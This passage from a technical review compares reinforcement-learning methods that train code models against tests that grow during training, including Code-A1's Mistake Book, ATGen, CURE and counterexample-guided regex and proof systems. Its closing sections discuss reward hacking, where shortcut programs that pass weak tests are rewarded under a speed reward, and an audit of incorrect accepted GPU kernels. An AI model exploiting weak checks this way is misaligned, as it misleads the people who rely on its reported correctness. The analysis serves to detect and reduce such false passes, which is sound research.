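Half of the tester's reward depends on how many of its tests are valid, and half on how hard they are. When Wang and colleagues removed the validity half, the tester's training became unstable. When they removed the difficulty half, the tester wrote trivial tests, and the coder earned high rewards that taught it little.

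### A test suite that forgets

For each problem, Code-A1 keeps a list of the tests that programs have failed, which Wang and colleagues call the Mistake Book. When training returns to a problem, Code-A1 runs the new programs on the stored tests as well as new ones. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored tests and the new tests. A program that passes three of four stored tests and 90% of the new ones earns 0.825.

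Unlike CEGIS, which never removes a test, the Mistake Book deletes some of its tests. Each stored test has a count that goes up when a program fails the test and down when a program passes it, and the system deletes the test when the count reaches zero. Some published examples have counts of 10, although the run visits each problem only three times, so the count presumably changes once per program rather than once per visit.

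If so, a test can be dropped while some of the coder's programs still fail it. Suppose a test has a count of 2, and on the next visit two of the eight new programs fail it and six pass. The two failures raise the count to 4 and the six passes lower it to zero, so the test is dropped although a quarter of the programs still fail it. On the third visit, a program with the same mistake loses reward only if the tester finds the mistake again. Over a longer run, this can lead to the problem in the earlier example, where a search that kept only its latest counterexample alternated forever between two wrong programs. Jha and Seshia's theory of learners with limited memory deals with the same kind of loss.

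Deleting tests that the coder always passes makes more sense with Code-A1's reward than with a speed reward like SuperCoder's. Code-A1 gives partial credit, so if the Mistake Book held 99 tests that the coder always passes and one that it always fails, the failure would lower the pass rate on stored tests by only one percentage point. Deleting the 99 easy tests would lower that pass rate to zero. SuperCoder's reward is zero unless a program passes every test, so easy tests cannot dilute a hard one, and keeping them only adds running time.

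### How much did the growing tests add?

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open coding models, on 9,688 problems. They compared Code-A1 with training on the fixed tests that came with the problems, and with training a single model to write both programs and tests. Scores are the percentage of correct programs, averaged over three public benchmarks of Python problems.

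| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Fixed tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 had the best average at every size, but beat the fixed tests by at most one percentage point. Training on the fixed tests had already added two to five points. Wang and colleagues give no spread across repeated training runs, so the smallest margin, 0.35 points, could easily be due to chance. They also call the fixed tests human-annotated, but the tests come from KodCode, a dataset described as synthetic in the title of its paper. The comparison therefore shows that learned tests can match the tests supplied with a dataset, but those may be weaker than tests a careful person would write.

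Removing parts of the method from the smallest model's training shows what each part contributes:

| Training of the 1.5-billion model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | 71.15 | 63.30 | 34.23 | 56.23 |
| Code-A1 | 72.69 | 63.33 | 34.82 | 56.95 |
| Code-A1 without the Mistake Book | 69.66 | 63.94 | 33.73 | 55.78 |
| Code-A1 with the program hidden from the tester | 68.66 | 62.99 | 33.34 | 55.00 |

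Without the Mistake Book, the average fell by 1.17 points, to below the average for training on fixed tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stored tests keep the coder from forgetting earlier corrections. The evidence is mixed, since the MBPP+ score was slightly higher without them. Still, any effect is notable because stored tests were available on only two of the run's three visits to each problem.

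Hiding the program from the tester hurt results more than removing the stored tests. Searching well for new counterexamples seems to have mattered more here than keeping old ones.

Wang and colleagues also used the trained tester to write a fixed test suite, then trained a new coder on it. The coder averaged 56.75, compared with 56.95 for the full method and 56.23 for the original tests. The fixed suite thus gave about 70% of the full method's gain over the original tests, and the remaining 0.2 points are too few to show that growing the suite during training is better. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose larger fixed suite also produced a better coder. Neither experiment rewarded speed, though, and a speed reward could favour mistakes that the tester had not encountered when it wrote the suite.

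### Who supplies the correct output?

*ATGen* describes a system that makes the wrong programs harder to catch instead of storing the tests. Its training data pairs each problem with a wrong program written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The tester writes one input and its expected output. It earns reward if that output matches the reference solution's, and more if the wrong program fails the test.

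Once the tester can catch a wrong program, the system samples new programs for the same problem, looking for one that passes the tester's latest test but fails a suite of human-written tests. It makes that program the tester's next exercise. Such programs became harder to find. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 samples increased their share of the training data from 17.1% to 23.0%, but raising it to 30 increased the share only to 23.7%.

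On 911 pairs set aside for evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter tester exposed 14.4% of the wrong programs before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 34.0%, and training with the harder programs raised it to 37.0%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. On the hardest third of the programs, the best trained tester exposed only 21.1% with a single test.

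These rates count a test only if the tester predicted the output correctly. By this measure, a version of the tester with more reward for finding failing inputs, and without the harder programs, exposed 30.1% of the wrong programs. When the reference solution supplied the outputs, the same tester's inputs exposed 62.6%. The second figure is the relevant one for optimization, because the target supplies the outputs and a tester for a speed reward only has to find the input.

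ATGen's tester also worked as a source of reward. After training, a coder rewarded using its tests wrote correct programs more often than coders trained on tests from two weaker generators. The comparison did not include a coder trained on human-written tests or measure how many wrong programs earned reward during training.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests without using a reference solution. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. CURE treats a program as correct if it passes all the tests that came with the problem, and as wrong otherwise. If all the programs treated as correct pass a new test, the test earns one point for each wrong program it rejects. Otherwise, it loses one point for each wrong program it accepts.

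Suppose ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and six fail. A new test that all ten pass and four of the other six fail earns 4 points. But if one of the ten is wrong because its 32-bit total can overflow, and the model writes a test with a very long list that exposes the error, CURE counts this as the rejection of a correct program. The test can then earn zero at best, so the reward discourages the tests that a growing suite needs. A target program would avoid the problem, because running it on the test's input shows whether the test's expected output is right.

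In CURE's main experiment, too, the coder's reward counts only the original tests, not the new ones. The experiment therefore measures whether learning to write tests makes a model better at coding. For models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the accuracy of generated tests rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points across five benchmarks, and the accuracy of programs rose by 5.3. Program accuracy rose by 9.0 points when the model wrote 16 programs and used 16 of its own tests to choose among them. In a separate run, another coder trained with rewards based on a trained model's tests instead of the original ones, and it made comparable gains.

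CURE's reward comes from a formula for when generated tests can tell right programs from wrong ones. Let p be the chance that a generated test is correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that it passes an incorrect test. Define

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, a correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than a wrong one, given enough tests. With m tests, the chance of this is at least roughly 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). When a target supplies the outputs, p is 1 and μ is 1 − a. In one CURE run, a was 36.5%. With a target, that would make μ about 0.64, and the formula would give a 95% chance at about 60 tests.

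The formula assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of passing each test. The 32-bit total breaks this assumption because it passes every test with a short list. Its a is 1 and its μ is 0, so no number of short lists can separate it from a correct program. An average of 36.5% can include a few programs that pass every time, which are the ones a speed reward would reinforce. Dristi and Dwyer found that 21 tests per problem missed as many wrong rewrites as three did, which also suggests that wrong programs don't all have the same chance of passing.

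### What becomes of a failed proof?

Systems with a real verifier mostly report a failed check to the model as text, as Fang and colleagues do with Alive2's error messages. A counterexample can then influence later candidates only through how the model uses that text.

Singh and colleagues gave the model error reports only after training. If a rewrite failed to compile or Alive2 rejected it, the system passed the report back to the model, which tried again. Nineteen programs failed at first, and all passed after two to nine rounds, with an average of 5.3. Seventeen had only syntax errors, and the other two had both syntax errors and changes in behaviour.

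A syntax error has no counterexample, because the program never runs. At most two of the 19 corrections could have used a counterexample, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can repair malformed code from error messages. The method does not store failing inputs, so an input that showed one rewrite to be wrong would not be used to check the next.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a failed proof usually produces no counterexample. Lean returns error messages and the statements that remain unproved, and the agent uses these to revise the program, the proof or both. To get a counterexample, the agent would have to run the two versions on many inputs and find one where they differ. That input would be a valid test for later candidates.

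### Showing the counterexample to the model

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, measured the effect of counterexamples on a task where the verifier always gives a correct answer. The model sees strings labelled as inside or outside a target set and has to work out the set's *regular expression*, a short pattern that describes it, by writing a pattern that fits the labels. For example, (ab)* describes the set containing the empty string, ab, abab and so on, because the star means "any number of repetitions".

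The verifier has access to the target pattern and builds a simple machine that accepts exactly the strings on which the model's pattern and the target disagree. If the machine accepts nothing, the two patterns are equivalent. Otherwise, the verifier returns some of the accepted strings, which are added to the examples in the model's next prompt. This is the CEGIS loop with a language model in place of the search, and the model's parameters never change.

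Liu and colleagues compared three ways of giving the model examples. The first used randomly chosen strings, and the second used counterexamples. The third added two steps, in which the model reviewed its previous attempt and the system made it revise any pattern that did not fit the stored examples. Patterns become harder as stars are nested more deeply, so the table gives the maximum nesting depth. Extended patterns also allow operations such as "not" and "and".

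| Patterns | Random strings | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, review and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, depth 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Simple, depth 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| Simple, depth 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended, depth 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Extended, depth 2 | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

The advantage over random strings is large, because random examples seldom include the few strings on which a nearly correct pattern is wrong.

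Liu and colleagues found that the model often wrote patterns that contradicted the examples in its prompt. The system therefore included a revision step, which checked each pattern against all the stored examples and sent it back to the model with any failures, up to a fixed number of times. In a smaller comparison with one run per pattern, removing this step lowered the success rate from 100% to 85.7% at depth 1, from 85.7% to 66.7% at depth 2, and from 76.2% to 66.7% at depth 3. Unlike the search in CEGIS, a language model can fail on a counterexample it has already seen, so its output needs a separate check against the stored tests.

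The model also found more patterns when the verifier grouped similar counterexamples. Strings such as S2#run and S8#run can expose the same mistake, so the verifier can combine them into one *clustered* counterexample, S[0-9]#run, which stands for all ten strings with a digit in that place. It finds these groups by looking for symbols that have the same effect on its machine. With clusters, the model found 18 of 21 simple patterns at depth 2 and 16 of 21 at depth 3, compared with 10 and 11 when it received separate strings.

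A cluster resembles the input generators in an earlier section, but the regular-expression verifier computes its clusters exactly from an automaton. Ordinary programs have no such automaton, so a person or a language model would have to guess the rule that defines a cluster and then test it on the target and the faulty candidate.

All four language models that Liu and colleagues tried showed these gains, though the strongest improved less. At depth 3, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 19.0% with random strings to 76.2% with the full method. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting went from 75.0% to 85.7%.

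Showing the model counterexamples was safe in this experiment because the verifier checked the final pattern on every possible string, so it could gain nothing by memorizing the examples.

Counterexamples can also help with proofs. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Given a finished program, a language model has to supply the loop invariants and other statements that Verus needs to prove it correct. When a proof fails, the model writes a short query for an SMT solver, which returns values of the program's variables for which the failed step does not hold.

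In one example, the task is to prove that a function finds the largest number in a list. Verus's query was 7,083 lines long, and its solver returned "unknown". The language model's simplified query assumed a list of two numbers and quickly produced a small counterexample, the list [−1, −1] with the loop at position 1 and the current maximum at 0. For mistakes in invariants, ExVerus then inserts these values into the loop and uses Verus to check whether the reported failure occurs. This catches many of the spurious counterexamples that a language model's query may produce.

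Yang and colleagues report that ExVerus completed 38% more proofs on average than the best earlier system, at about $0.04 per task. The comparison is between two whole systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the counterexamples. Better proof repair would still help a speed reward given only to proved programs, because fewer correct programs would go unrewarded.

However, these counterexamples do not belong in a test suite, because they are states in the middle of a loop that the program may never reach. If the function starts its maximum at the first number in the list, the maximum can never be 0 when both numbers are −1. This counterexample is evidence that the invariant is too weak to rule that state out, not that the program has a bug.

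### From correct code to fast code

None of these experiments adds inputs found by a verifier to a speed reward and then counts the remaining false passes with an independent check. Each has some of the necessary parts:

| Training system | Does speed earn reward? | What happens to a failing input? | What decides whether the coder's program is correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder | Yes | The tests stay fixed | About nine tests per program |
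| Chambon and colleagues | Yes | The tests stay fixed during training | A larger, filtered suite |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, in a later stage | Error messages go into later prompts | Alive2, for every candidate |
| Code-A1 | No | Stays until programs pass it often enough | New and stored tests, checked by a reference solution |
| CURE | No | New tests do not affect the coder's reward | The problem's original tests |

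Code-A1 gives the best reason to expect that a growing suite would work. It shows that a coder can keep improving while its tests change. It also shows that a system can find many new failing inputs if it has a reference program to supply the outputs, and a speed reward always has one.

But under a speed reward, the mistakes that the tester misses would matter more. If tests catch a shortcut on roughly 62.6% of tasks, which is *ATGen*'s figure, then by the earlier break-even rule the shortcut still earns more than correct code if it runs more than about 2.7 times as fast. Several tests per program would catch more shortcuts, as long as they did not all miss the same ones.

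There is also evidence that searches for speed produce many false passes when the checks are weak. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU kernels one optimization system had accepted. The audit covered a search for fast programs, not a trained policy, so it does not show how often training would reinforce such kernels.

A direct experiment would train the same model on the same tasks in at least three ways. The first run would use fixed tests. The second would verify a sample of the passing candidates and give zero reward to those the verifier refutes, but would not store the counterexamples. The third would do the same and also add each counterexample to the task's tests. Giving the second and third runs equal checking budgets would separate the effect of storing counterexamples from the effect of the verifier. A fourth run, with a large suite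 built in advance, would show whether growing the suite during training is better than building it beforehand, which Code-A1's results leave open. Every run would have to visit each task several times.

Afterwards, the researchers would check a random sample of rewarded programs from each run with a stronger method that none of the runs had used. Suppose fixed tests left 7% of the rewarded programs wrong, the share that Dristi and Dwyer's figures suggest for untrained models, and the growing suite halved that share. The researchers would need to check about 630 programs per run to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would also need several training runs of each kind, because two runs with identical settings can produce models that behave differently.
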